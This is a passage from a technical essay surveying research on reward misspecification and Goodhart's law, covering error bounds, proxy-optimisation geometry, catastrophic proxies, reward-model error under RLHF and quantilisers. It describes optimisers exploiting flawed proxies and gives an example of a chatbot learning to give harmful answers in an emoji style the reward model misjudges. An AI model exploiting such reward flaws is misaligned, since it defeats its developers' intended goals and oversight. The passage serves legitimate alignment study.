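4. Hence L ≤ 2γε + γL, which rearranges to L ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ).

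The agent can lose up to 2γε at every step. If the immediate rewards are also uncertain by up to ε′, the bound on total discounted loss becomes (2γε + 2ε′)/(1 − γ). If the agent uses estimates of the value of each action, as in Q-learning, the bound is 2ε/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, values run from 0 to 100, so an error of 1% of the range is ε = 1. The bound on the loss is then 2 × 0.99 × 1/0.01 = 198, which is uninformative because no policy can lose more than 100.

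The loss itself can be nearly this bad. Suppose a robot in a corridor can wait, for a reward of 0.02, or enter a workshop. Entering earns 1, and so does every step in the workshop from then on. The true value of both places is 100. Suppose the estimates are 100.5 for the corridor and 99.5 for the workshop, so that both errors are only 0.5% of the range. The agent compares

- waiting: 0.02 + 0.99 × 100.5 = 99.515
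- entering: 1 + 0.99 × 99.5 = 99.505

and decides to wait. It faces the same comparison at the next step and waits again, forever. Its return is 2 instead of 100.

An error of 0.01 in the reward can also shift the optimal values by as much as 1, but the resulting policy loses at most 2 in value, because an agent with the wrong reward function can still compare complete plans by a single consistent standard. The robot's estimates are inconsistent because they assign 100.5 to the corridor, and waiting there never yields that much. If the robot kept learning from its experience, it would gradually lower the estimate for the corridor and eventually leave. But Singh and Yee's theorem concerns an agent whose value function stays fixed.

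As Singh and Yee explain, we can also measure this kind of inconsistency without knowing f, by comparing g(s) with the best one-step look-ahead, which is the highest value of r(s, a) + γE[g(s′)] over all actions. If the two differ by at most d in every state, then g is within d/(1 − γ) of f. For the robot, d is 100.5 − 99.515 = 0.985, so the upper limit on the value error is 98.5, although the actual error is 0.5. To guarantee a loss of at most 2 in this way, d would have to be about 0.0001 or less.

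Singh and Yee add that an agent may lose little discounted return and still be far from succeeding at its task. Suppose the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal 50 steps away, and γ = 0.9. The discounted return from reaching the goal is about 0.005, so an agent that never reaches it loses only that much. Raising γ increases this return but also weakens the error bound.

#### Errors in repeated learning

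Many reinforcement learning methods don't estimate the optimal value function in one go. In approximate policy iteration, the agent estimates the value of its current policy, switches to the greedy policy for that estimate, and repeats. If each estimate is within ε of the current policy's true value everywhere, the loss in the long run is at most

2γε/(1 − γ)².

In *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration*, Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári credit this bound to Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis. They also cite a similar bound by Munos for value iteration, which updates the value estimates directly.

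The extra factor of 1/(1 − γ) arises because each round can add new errors before the old ones have died away. With perfect estimates, one round multiplies the remaining loss by at most γ. With imperfect ones, it may also add up to 2γε/(1 − γ). The loss stops growing when L = γL + 2γε/(1 − γ), which gives the bound above. The lecture notes *Approximate dynamic programming* extend the bound to include errors in picking the greedy action, which add a term with the same squared denominator.

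The table compares these bounds for γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1.

| What is within ε of the truth everywhere | Bound on the loss | Bound if the error is 1% of the range | Error that guarantees a loss of at most 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of a single choice | 2ε | 2% | 1% |
| Reward at every step | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 2% | 1% |
| Optimal state values, used greedily | 2γε/(1 − γ) | 198% | 0.01% |
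| Optimal action values, used greedily | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 200% | 0.01% |
| State values in each round of policy iteration | 2γε/(1 − γ)² | 19,800% | 0.0001% |

All percentages are relative to the range of the quantity concerned. Closeness everywhere is enough in every row, but for value functions the error may have to be smaller than is achievable in practice. Over horizons this long, accuracy to 1% in a learned value function gives no useful guarantee.

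Farahmand and colleagues criticise these worst-case limits as pessimistic, since a learning algorithm may have a small average error and a very large maximum error. Their own bounds use the average error over the sampling distribution, multiplied by a factor that measures how much the visits of future policies differ from that distribution. With N states and uniform sampling, the largest possible density ratio is N, but the root-mean-square ratio they use is at most √N. They also show that the influence of errors in early rounds decays exponentially, so it makes sense to use more data in the later rounds. Their analysis gives better guarantees from average error, but those guarantees depend on coverage, which a uniform bound avoids.

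### How optimisation can turn gains into losses

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) find that as an optimiser pushes harder on a proxy, true reward often rises at first and then falls, even in small, fully known environments. Their paper, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, which prompted Wentworth's comment, explains this geometrically.

They describe a policy π by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted:

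η^π(s, a) = Σ_t γ^t · Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a).

This list of numbers is the policy's occupancy measure, η^π. A policy's expected return is the sum of η^π(s, a)·R(s, a) over all states and actions, so it is linear in the occupancy measure. With finitely many states and actions, the occupancy measures of all policies form a polytope, a convex shape with flat faces, and every corner corresponds to a deterministic policy. A reward function defines a direction in this space, and maximising expected return means going as far as possible in that direction within the polytope.

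The polytope has fewer dimensions than the space that contains it. With two states and two actions, for example, each policy is a list of four numbers, but all the lists lie in a two-dimensional plane. Only the part of the reward direction within this plane affects the ranking of policies, so Karwowski and colleagues project both reward functions onto the plane and measure the angle θ between them. This angle is a version of the STARC distance. It is zero when the two reward functions rank policies identically and 180 degrees when they rank them in opposite order.

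When a proxy differs slightly from the true reward, optimising the proxy can first increase the true reward and then reduce it. For example, suppose a person is in the middle of a room where the proxy increases towards the east and the true reward increases towards the north-east, so that θ is 45 degrees. The person walks east, and each metre adds 1 to the proxy and 0.71 to the true reward. They then reach a slanted wall and can keep increasing the proxy only by walking along it, in a direction 20 degrees east of south. Each metre now adds 0.34 to the proxy but subtracts 0.42 from the true reward.

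If the true reward had pointed only 10 degrees north of east, sliding along the wall would still have raised it by 0.17 per metre. In this two-dimensional example, the loss occurs when the line perpendicular to the wall lies between the two reward directions. Fewer wall orientations meet this condition when the angle between those directions is small.

The walls of the polytope are the points where the policy has stopped taking some action, since no action can have a negative frequency. An optimiser that always takes the steepest available route hits a series of walls and changes direction at each one. Each turn takes it further from the direction in which the proxy increases fastest, so the proxy gain per unit of distance keeps falling. The true reward may start to fall after any of these turns, so the risk increases as optimisation continues.

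#### How often true reward falls

Karwowski and colleagues tested this in grids, grids with a cliff, branching trees and environments with random transitions, the last with up to 512 states. They drew pairs of random reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and made ten proxies by mixing in more and more of the other. They optimised each proxy at increasing strength by two methods, one that adds a bonus for randomness in the agent's actions and one that chooses actions with Boltzmann probabilities. In both, the strength of optimisation depends on how much randomness remains.

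True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The drop is the highest true return along the way minus the final one, with returns scaled so that the worst policy has 0 and the best has 1. In follow-up experiments that varied one feature at a time, the fitted trends imply an average drop of about 0.5% to 3% of this range, including the many runs with no drop. Larger angles went with larger drops, though the correlation was only 0.29. Less discounting of the future also went with slightly larger drops, and the number of states had no significant effect.

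These results are compatible with the 2ε bound, because most of the proxies were not uniformly close to the true reward. In many of the environments, the non-terminal rewards were random numbers between −1 and 0. In a large environment, a half-and-half mixture of two such reward functions is likely to be wrong by nearly 0.5 in some state. With γ = 0.9, the bound on the regret is then about 10, roughly the most a policy could gain or lose. The experiments do show that the true reward can start to fall well before anything exotic happens. If Goodhart's law means any fall in true value under optimisation, Wentworth's slogan is too strong, since ordinary approximation errors can cause one. But his claim is about large losses, and the theorem supports that claim.

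The 19.3% frequency is also weak evidence about real systems. The commenter who disliked the reward bound calls selecting reward functions at random an "extremely dubious assumption", since random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually almost perpendicular. The commenter also doubts that reinforcement learning on language models resembles steepest ascent through a polytope.

#### Stopping before the fall

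The geometry also suggests when to stop. Suppose we know that the true reward is within an angle θ of the proxy. A step from policy π to policy π′ could lower some true reward compatible with this if and only if

(J_g(π′) − J_g(π)) / ‖η^π′ − η^π‖ < sin θ · ‖Mg‖,

where ‖η^π′ − η^π‖ is the distance moved and Mg is the proxy reward after projection onto the plane. The optimiser stops at the first such step. In the room, sliding along the wall gains 0.34 per metre and the person's highest possible rate is 1. With θ = 45 degrees the threshold is 0.71, so they stop at the wall. With θ = 10 degrees it is 0.17, so they carry on.

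This rule prevented the true reward from falling in every experiment, but it gave up a lot of potential improvement because it stops as soon as any possible true reward might fall, even if the actual one would keep rising.

| Environment | Average true reward lost by stopping early | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |
| Branching tree | 20–21% | 9–10% |
| Grid | 29–31% | 21–22% |
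| Grid with a penalty-free path | 41% | 36–37% |
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 42–44% |

One commenter on the forum post suspects that the rule would usually stop too early to be useful. If an agent playing the video game Mario gets a point for each step to the right, a little optimisation of this proxy also makes Mario more likely to fall into the first pit. The true reward might therefore be for falling into pits, so the agent would have to stop before learning to jump over one. Another commenter answers that a limit on the angle excludes true rewards so opposed to the proxy, but concedes that how to obtain such a limit is a big open question.

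Karwowski and colleagues suggest gathering more information at the stopping point. They analyse, only in theory, a version of the method that obtains a better proxy, with a smaller limit on the angle, whenever it can no longer guarantee improvement. If the limits shrink towards zero, the procedure ends at the policy that is best for the true reward.

### Wentworth's criticism and the author's reply

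Wentworth objects that the stopping rule needs a limit on the angle between the proxy and the truth, and so assumes that the proxy approximates the truth. Wentworth argues that this approximation is missing in practice. In the snake and nail cases, it broke down completely once people started to optimise.

One of the paper's authors replies that the disagreement comes from how the paper measures distance. The angle gives every combination of state and action the same weight, however rarely a policy visits it. Officials who watched people catch wild snakes would have thought the bounty closely matched their goal, but only because they were looking at the states which that behaviour produced. Giving equal weight to states with snake farms would have shown a large angle from the start. The author says equal weighting captures something about generalisation, because it requires the two rewards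 to be similar across most states and actions. The author also admits that many of the numbers the method needs are hard to estimate.

A third participant finds equal weighting strange. Two reward functions might be almost perfectly aligned by this measure because they agree on a vast number of very unlikely states, even though they disagree on the few that are likely to occur.

The author's reply works for proxies that fail across a large part of the state space, as the snake bounty arguably does, but not for proxies that fail in only a few states, because weighting states equally is a kind of averaging. In the earlier example with a million options, the proxy is wrong only about the worst option, and maximising the proxy selects that option. The angle between the two functions is still only about 0.4 degrees.

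The stopping rule would still guarantee that true value doesn't fall if it were given the correct angle. But a tester who estimated the angle from 1,000 random options would have a 99.9% chance of missing the bad one. The estimated angle and the threshold would then both be zero, so the optimiser would never stop. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that if the supplied limit is too small, the result may be as bad as with no stopping rule.

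## The view that closeness checked on samples is not enough

In the last example, a test on 1,000 random options would almost certainly have missed the one bad option in a million, and an optimiser would have picked it. Cross and colleagues argue that this weakness is general. In their model of a continuous world, if a test tolerates any exceptions, some proxy passes it and still leads to the worst possible outcome when optimised. Their theorems formalise an older claim that human value is fragile, meaning that a small change in what an optimiser pursues may destroy almost everything people care about.

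### Leaving out one thing people value

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky (2009) argues that an agent could have nearly all human values and still produce a worthless future. One of his example agents lacks only the human dislike of repetition, so it finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time. Another wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A third makes real discoveries but places no value on conscious experience, and nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether this last case is possible.

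"A single blow and all value shatters," he writes, though he adds that only some omissions would do this. The post offers thought experiments, not proofs, and he says the full argument depends on most of his earlier writing. The examples don't show why an optimiser missing one value would do so much damage, instead of producing a slightly worse version of a good future.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, propose competition for resources as a mechanism. In their model, a state of the world is a list of attributes, and people want more of each. Resources are limited, so the attributes cannot all be high at once. The designers give a robot a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot increases this proxy as far as resources allow.

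One example is a system that recommends online content. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the true utility is the sum of these four quantities. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. Revenue and engagement are the easiest to measure, so the designers use their sum as the proxy.

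Suppose revenue and engagement start at 3 each and diversity and well-being at 6 each, for a true utility of 18. The system can first use spare resources to raise revenue and engagement to about 3.74 each, which raises true utility to 19.5. It can then increase the proxy only by taking resources from diversity and well-being. Revenue and engagement end at 7.07 each, diversity and well-being at 0, and true utility at 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that true utility eventually falls below its starting level whichever two attributes the designers put in the proxy.

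A short proof shows why the omitted attributes do so badly. If optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute must be at its lowest possible level there. Otherwise the robot could lower that attribute further, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score.

#### How bad can it get?

Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives a simpler example with two attributes, happiness x and beauty y. True utility is x + y, a state is affordable if 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and the proxy is x alone. The best affordable state has x = y = 3.32 and a utility of 6.64. An optimiser that cares only about happiness pushes beauty to its minimum, so the result depends on what that minimum is:

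| Lowest possible beauty | Final happiness | Final true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

Lowering beauty from 0 to −10 increases happiness by only 0.07, but the optimiser still does so because the proxy gives beauty no weight.

The main theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell generalises this table. It assumes that, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states worth at least u is compact (closed and bounded). Roughly, going far enough in any direction makes the state either infeasible or worse than u. Under this condition, optimising any proxy that omits an attribute eventually brings true utility down to u or below, for any choice of u, provided that the omitted attribute can fall low enough. Conversely, if the condition fails, there is some incomplete proxy for which this result does not hold.

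Neth illustrates the failure with a different pair of functions. Suppose a state is feasible if x + y ≤ 5, and its true utility is x + 2y. Moving a unit of resources from x to y always raises true utility by 1, so a proxy that ignores x is harmless. Omitting an attribute does damage when the trade-off between attributes gets worse as more resources are moved.

A test on samples can easily miss an omission of this kind. If beauty is between 2.95 and 3.05 in every sampled state, the proxy x + 3 is within 0.05 of the true utility on all the data. Maximising the proxy still leads to the state with happiness 4.25 and no beauty, where the proxy is too high by 3.

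#### Two remedies within the model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest preventing the robot from changing the attributes that the proxy omits. If happiness and beauty both start at 3 and beauty has to stay there, the robot can raise happiness to 3.58, and true utility rises from 6 to 6.58. Any gain in the proxy is then also a gain in true utility. But this requires keeping the robot from changing a large set of attributes that nobody has listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to remain difficult.

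Their other suggestion is that people regularly check the state of the world and give the robot a new proxy, made up of the attributes that currently matter most for the resources they use. In the worst case this fails, because the robot might sacrifice a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain, and the only safe response is to switch it off immediately. If the robot never wastes resources in this way, and changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up, each round is guaranteed to be an improvement. Together, the two remedies make the process converge to the best state the available resources allow.

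### Neth's objections

Neth argues that the compactness condition is too weak in one respect and too strong in another. It is too weak because it doesn't imply that optimising the proxy makes things worse. For example, if happiness and beauty both start at 2 and neither can go below 0, maximising happiness raises true utility from 4 to 4.25. The condition holds in this case, but the lower limit on beauty prevents the harm.

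The condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower bound. Suppose we replace x + y by 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which ranks all states in the same order but is always between 0 and 1. The condition now fails, since every feasible state is worth at least 0 and these states extend without limit. Yet maximising happiness leads to the same corner as before. The proxies considered here include value functions that run from 0 to 1, like those of Cross and colleagues, and these can never satisfy the condition.

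The first objection helps to explain which of Yudkowsky's "single blows" would destroy all value. Setting beauty to 0 was tolerable because true utility was a sum, so happiness could make up for the loss. If true utility were the product x·y, the same corner would be worth 0, compared with about 11 at the best state. Yudkowsky's examples fit a product better than a sum, since no amount of discovery makes up for having nobody to experience it. Whether human values have this structure is an ethical question that the theorem cannot settle.

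Neth also points out that a proxy can be simpler than the truth without omitting anything. If people care about two things in unknown proportions, a designer may add them up with equal weights. Another kind of proxy measures something people don't care about but which is usually correlated with what they want. The theorem also describes only the long run, which could be very long, because the model doesn't limit how quickly the optimiser moves.

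### What makes a proxy catastrophic

Cross and colleagues define the harm without assuming that anything is missing from the proxy. Let Ω_k(g, p) be the distribution over states that an optimiser Ω produces when it starts from p and optimises g with power k. They call g η-catastrophic for f if

limsup_{k→∞} E_{x∼Ω_k(g,p)}[f(x)] ≤ η

for every optimiser and every starting distribution that covers all the states. As k increases without limit, the expected true value therefore ends up no higher than η, or approaches η from above. If η is the lowest value that f takes, g is simply called catastrophic.

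This definition is demanding because it has to hold for every optimiser. Suppose a proxy gives its top score to two options, one excellent and one terrible. Some optimisers would choose the excellent one, so the proxy isn't catastrophic, even though it's unreliable. The earlier proxy for 1,000 options is catastrophic because every optimiser chooses the single worthless option with the highest score.

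#### Every attribute included, with the wrong weights

One of their theorems is about the kind of proxy Neth describes, which depends on all the right attributes but trades them off differently. They call g a trade-off proxy if it is a continuous function of the same attributes as f and increases with each of them. The Pareto frontier is the set of states where no attribute can increase without another decreasing. They prove that, if the attributes have limited ranges, an η-catastrophic trade-off proxy exists if and only if some state on this frontier has a true value of η or less.

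In the happiness-and-beauty example with a lower limit of 0, the frontier is the curve from all beauty to all happiness, and its two ends are its worst points, each worth 4.25. Optimising a proxy that gives happiness more than 19 times the weight of beauty leads to the all-happiness end, so it does as much harm as optimising a proxy that leaves beauty out.

Cross and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. If the agent optimises some proxy that trades off these goals, it gives up satisfaction completely to serve as many cheap meals as possible.

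The theorem also limits the damage, because optimising a trade-off proxy always leads to the frontier and so the result is never worse than the worst state there. The result can be fully catastrophic only if the worst state of all is on the frontier. In most natural cases the worst state has little of everything, and optimising any trade-off proxy leads away from it. Cross and colleagues describe a rhombus-shaped set of possible states where a fully catastrophic result can occur, but concede that such shapes are not very natural.

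This condition also does not measure closeness, because it allows the weights to be wrong by any factor. For example, if the proxy gives happiness twice the weight of beauty, the optimiser reaches a true utility of 6.47 instead of 6.64. Even when the proxy includes every attribute, the loss of true utility can be large, but it may be very small if the error in the weights is moderate.

### Tests that allow a few exceptions

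The other theorems of Cross and colleagues do concern closeness. The simplest are about the test for finite worlds, which allows f and g to differ in at most a fraction β of the states.

If people's values differ between states but no state has the perfect value of 1, a catastrophic proxy passes this test exactly when β ≥ 1/N, where N is the number of states. The proof starts from f and changes only the worst state's score, setting it to 1. That state becomes the unique maximum of the proxy g, so every optimiser ends up there. If β is below 1/N, the test allows no errors, so f is the only proxy that passes.

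Suppose an agent controls two railway switches, each of which sends one train either straight on or into a turn. If both trains turn, they crash.

| State of the switches | True value | Value under a catastrophic proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy is right about three of the four states, so it passes a test with β = 0.25. Ten switches have 1,024 possible settings, so a test would have to limit the error rate to below 0.1% to exclude every catastrophic proxy. With 30 switches, the limit would have to be below one in a billion.

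Perfect states make the requirement less strict. If M states have a true value of 1 and f takes at least three different values, then a catastrophic proxy exists exactly when β ≥ (M + 1)/N. This is because g has to lower the scores of all M perfect states and raise the score of the worst state. If one perfect state keeps a score of 1, some optimiser can choose it. With ten perfect states out of 1,000, for example, β has to be at least 1.1% for a catastrophic proxy to exist.

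A stricter test can still allow bad results. Suppose the proxy scores all ten perfect states correctly but also gives the worst state a score of 1. A Boltzmann optimiser that starts with equal probabilities ends up in the worst state one time in eleven, and another optimiser might end up there every time.

### Thin spikes in a continuous world

In the continuous model of Cross and colleagues, a state is a point in [0, 1]^n, which could describe the positions of many atoms in a box. Both f and g are continuous and take every value from 0 to 1. The test is the earlier one with a tolerance α and an exception rate β.

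The theorem is that for every f, and every α and β between 0 and 1, some catastrophic proxy passes. Making the test stricter never excludes them all. The proof builds such a proxy as follows:

1. Choose λ as the smaller of α/2 and 1/4. Raise all values of f below λ to λ, and lower all values above 1 − λ to 1 − λ. This changes f by at most α/2, so it creates no exceptions, and the function no longer reaches 0 or 1 anywhere.
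2. Find a state b with f(b) = 0, the worst possible. Add a narrow spike there that rises to exactly 1.
3. Choose some other state a and add a narrow spike that goes down to 0, so that g covers the whole range from 0 to 1 as required.
4. Make both spikes so narrow that D gives them a combined probability below β.

All exceptions are inside the two spikes, so g passes the test. The only maximum of g is at b, so the optimiser concentrates more and more probability near b. Since f is continuous, the true value is close to 0 around b, so the expected true value falls to 0.

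For f(x) = x with uniform sampling and α = β = 0.01, we can put the upward spike at x = 0 and the downward spike at x = 0.5, each extending 0.003 from its centre. The proxy is then within 0.005 of the true value on at least 99.1% of the options, but it is highest at x = 0, which is the worst option.

#### The difference one exception makes

If the error never exceeds the tolerance α, the 2ε bound applies and maximising the proxy loses at most 2α, which is 2% of the range when α = 0.01. If the test allows an exception rate of even one in a billion, the loss can be 100% of the range. Reducing α does not help, because the error on the exceptions can still be as large as the scale allows.

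The worst-case loss is therefore the same whether the exception rate β is 1% or one in a billion, and it drops to 2α only when there are no exceptions. Even if we know that a proxy is accurate on 99.9% of cases, we can't tell how bad the result of maximising it could be unless we also know something about the other 0.1%.

#### What the proof needs

One of the construction's three assumptions is that the functions can be as steep as necessary. A limit on steepness would rule out the narrowest spikes, as it ruled out proxy B's, but the protection this gives depends on the data and the number of dimensions.

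The proof also requires D to have a probability density, so that no single point has positive probability. This condition fails if the tester always samples the worst state b. A proxy that passes must then be nearly right at b and cannot peak there. But Cross and colleagues note that a proxy with a spike right next to b still passes, and the true value at that spike can be arbitrarily close to 0.

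The remaining assumption is unlimited optimising power. A narrow spike starts with a tiny probability, so a weak optimiser may hardly ever land on it. But under the Boltzmann formula, the power required grows slowly as the spike becomes rarer. In the example with 1,000 options, where the ordinary options scored 0.5 and the bad one scored 1, the bad option reaches a probability of one half at about k = 14. If it were a million times rarer, starting at one in a billion, it would reach one half at about k = 41, which is only three times the power. The formula assumes, however, that the optimiser can weigh every option, whereas a real search has to find the spike first.

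### What a low average error can guarantee

Training methods usually minimise an average error instead of counting exceptions. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in a summary of their paper for the machine learning conference ICML, ask when a low average error guarantees low regret. They consider finitely many states and actions, and sample pairs of a state and an action from a distribution D. The error δ and the regret are both relative to their possible ranges:

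E_{(s,a)∼D} |f(s, a) − g(s, a)| / (max f − min f) ≤ δ,

regret of π = (max J_f − J_f(π)) / (max J_f − min J_f).

A regret of 0 means the policy is optimal for the true reward, and 1 means it is as bad as possible. For a given δ and a permitted regret L, they call D safe if every proxy with an average error of at most δ leads to a regret below L, whichever of its optimal policies the optimiser finds, and unsafe otherwise.

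Their first result is that if D gives every state-action pair a positive probability, then for any permitted regret above zero, a small enough δ makes D safe. This is because g must approach f at every pair as the average error approaches zero, so the policies that are optimal for g eventually fall within the permitted regret under f.

#### How small the error has to be

The difficulty is the size of this δ. Fluri and colleagues prove that D is safe if

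δ < ((1 − γ)/√2) · ((max J_f − min J_f)/(max f − min f)) · q · L,

where q is the probability that D gives to its rarest state-action pair. The rarest pair matters because a proxy can put all of its error there, which makes the largest error δ/q, as with the 1,000 options. Putting this into the earlier bound of 2ε/(1 − γ) gives almost the same formula, but with 1/2 in place of 1/√2.

Suppose there are a million pairs, all equally likely under D, and we permit a regret of 0.1. Then q is 10⁻⁶. The factors involving γ and the two ranges multiply to at most 1, because returns cannot vary by more than the reward range divided by 1 − γ. By the formula, δ must therefore be below about 7 × 10⁻⁸, and smaller still if all policies have similar returns.

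Fluri and colleagues show that this bound is tight up to a factor of √2, and a one-step example shows why it can't be relaxed much. Suppose that, of a million options, the best is worth 1, another is worth 0.9, and the rest are worth between 0 and 0.9. The proxy scores every option correctly except the one worth 0.9, which it scores slightly above 1. An optimiser picks that option and loses 0.1, even though the proxy's average error across all the options is only just over 10⁻⁷.

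A million pairs is also very few for a language model. If a model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, or word fragments, a single prompt has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token responses. Even if D gave them all the same probability, the formula would require δ to be below about 10⁻⁴⁸, which no training procedure could achieve.

These numbers agree with the finite theorem of Cross and colleagues, which requires the exception rate to be below 1/N. In both cases, a test on samples gives a guarantee only when it is strict enough to bound the error at every point, which makes it a uniform bound.

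#### When a given error is too large

In practice, developers train until the error is reasonably low rather than choosing δ to suit the rarest pair. Fluri and colleagues therefore also fix δ and ask which distributions are unsafe. They prove that D is unsafe if some policy has a regret of at least L and the state-action pairs it visits have a combined probability below δ under D.

The proof again constructs a bad proxy, g, which equals f except that every pair the bad policy visits gets the highest reward that f gives. The bad policy earns this reward at every step, so no other policy can do better under g. The error at each changed pair is at most the full reward range, and the total probability of these pairs is below δ, so the average error is also below δ.

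Their example is a chatbot whose reward model has learned to penalise helpful answers to dangerous questions. A harmful answer can be written in many styles, such as in another language or with every space replaced by a cat emoji. The training data contain almost no answers in the emoji style, so the reward model could score them highly without a noticeable increase in its error. A chatbot that maximises this reward model might then learn to give harmful answers in this style.

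Adding emoji answers to the data would cover only one of many such styles. Suppose δ is 0.01 and there are 101 bad policies, no two of which ever visit the same state-action pair. The probabilities that D gives to each policy's pairs add up to at most 1, so at least one policy's pairs have a total probability below 0.01, and D is unsafe. This holds for every distribution, so if there are enough bad policies that don't overlap, no choice of data is safe at that level of error. Fluri and colleagues think this situation is fairly common, because a language model has a huge number of possible answer styles.

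This does not contradict their first result. Any distribution that covers every pair is safe if δ is small enough, but for any fixed δ, a sufficiently large environment can make every distribution unsafe.

#### Regularisation and RLHF

Fluri and colleagues extend their results to regularised training, which includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, as RLHF usually does.

If D covers every pair and the reference policy is not already the best one under the true reward with the penalty included, then a small enough δ guarantees that the trained policy has lower regret than the reference policy. As before, δ may have to be extremely small.

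Suppose a deterministic policy is the worst possible under f. D is unsafe if the pairs this policy visits have a combined probability under D of at most δ/(1 + C), where C is a finite number that depends on the environment, the penalty, the permitted regret and the policy. So the penalty changes how rare the bad behaviour has to be in the data for D to be unsafe, but doesn't remove the problem.

For example, suppose ordinary responses are worth 1 and the reward model scores them correctly. One harmful response is worth 0, and the starting model gives it once in a million times. Without a penalty, the optimiser picks the harmful response as soon as its score exceeds 1. With the usual RLHF penalty at a strength of 0.1, the score must reach about 2.7 before the trained model gives this response 95% of the time. If the training data come from the starting model, an error of 2.7 on this response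 adds only 0.0000027 to the average error.

Fluri and colleagues show that a low average error in the reward implies a low value of many common training objectives, so a bad proxy with low average error would also score well on those objectives. They analyse RLHF separately, find that its training method does not avoid the worst cases, and warn that it might make a policy worse.

### Existence and likelihood

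These theorems prove that a bad proxy can pass a test, but not that training would produce such a proxy. Cross and colleagues concede that their spiked proxy is "not particularly natural", and expect that most natural proxies that pass a strict test would be well aligned with people's values. Calculating the probability of catastrophe would require a probability distribution over the proxies that training might produce, which their model does not include.

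One candidate they consider is to give a function a higher probability the shorter the computer program that calculates it, since there is some evidence that machine learning favours simple functions. But the length of a program depends on the programming language, and the spiked proxy would count as simple in a language with a built-in command for it. Cross and colleagues note that the choice of language, or more exactly of universal Turing machine, can make the probability of any given function arbitrarily large or small. An answer would require knowing which functions are simple for an actual training process.

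Fluri and colleagues similarly concede that they treat training as a black box and ask only whether a bad reward model with a low error exists. Deep learning often does better than worst-case analysis suggests, and they expect the same of reward learning. They suggest that their results might explain jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to give answers its developers tried to prevent. They leave open how many real failures have this cause. A jailbreak could also work because the language model generalised badly from a correct reward, so jailbreaks are only weak evidence of a faulty reward model. Fluri and colleagues call their results weak evidence that current alignment techniques are not ready for high-stakes use.

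A false peak can do harm without being at the worst state. The spiked proxy puts it exactly there, which is partly why that proxy is unnatural, since a learned function has no obvious reason to make its largest error at the worst state. But if a false peak is higher than everything else and its position is random, the optimiser gets the value of a random state. For f(x) = x this is 0.5 on average, so half of the available value is lost. If Yudkowsky is right that almost all possible futures are worthless by human standards, a randomly placed false peak would nearly always be at a worthless one.

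## The view that the optimiser should be limited

The spikes in the last section did harm because the optimiser could put all its probability on options that the sampling distribution D almost never produces. On the next view, learned proxies may have such spikes, so the optimiser should be restricted. If the optimised policy has to stay close enough to D, a small average error in the proxy is enough.

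### Capping the density ratio

Recall that if the optimised policy π makes no option more than K times as likely as D does, its average error is at most K times the average error δ under D. The proof takes two lines, since π(x) ≤ K·D(x) for every option x:

E_{x∼π} |f(x) − g(x)| = Σ_x π(x)·|f(x) − g(x)|
≤ K · Σ_x D(x)·|f(x) − g(x)| = K·δ.

By the same argument, if a share β of D's samples have errors above the tolerance, the share under π is at most Kβ.

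The 2ε proof also works with Kδ in place of ε. If π̂ has the highest expected proxy score among the policies that satisfy the cap, its true value is within 2Kδ of the best true value among those policies. Its true value is also at most (K + 1)δ below that of D, the starting point.

In the example with 1,000 options, a cap of K = 10 limits the misjudged option to a probability of 1%. The average true value then falls only from 0.4995 to 0.495, whereas it is 0.022 under the Boltzmann optimiser at k = 20.

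Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, use this inequality to analyse offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from recorded data without trying new actions. They point out that density ratios multiply over time. If a policy makes each action up to c times as likely, a sequence of H actions can become c^H times as likely. For a response of 100 tokens, a factor of 1.1 per token can make the whole response almost 14,000 times as likely, while a factor of 1.01 can make it only about 2.7 times as likely.

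In some environments we can avoid this growth by comparing how often two policies take each action in each state, instead of comparing whole sequences. Jiang and Xie give the example of an environment with one state and two actions, where the data comes from an agent that chooses at random. A policy that always takes the same action makes its own sequence 2^H times as likely as the random agent does, but it makes the action only twice as likely. This doesn't help with language models, because the state is the text so far, and different sequences of tokens never lead to the same state.

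### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned the cap into a decision rule, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A q-quantiliser ranks the options by proxy score and picks one at random, in proportion to D, from the top fraction q. D might be the actions a human could take, weighted by how likely a human is to take them. An agent could approximate the rule by drawing 10,000 options from D, scoring them all and choosing at random among the best 100.

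The quantiliser makes each option in the top fraction 1/q times as likely as it is under D and never chooses the others, so it satisfies the cap with K = 1/q. On average, it therefore does at most 1/q times as much harm as D. For example, if D enters some disastrous region once in a million choices, a 0.01-quantiliser enters it at most once in 10,000.

The forum post *when to use quantilization* explains Taylor's proof that no other rule offers a better trade-off. A policy that gives some option x a probability above D(x)/q has no such guarantee, because all the harm might be concentrated at x. Among the policies that stay within this cap, the one with the highest expected proxy score gives the highest-scoring options as much probability as the cap allows, which is what a quantiliser does.

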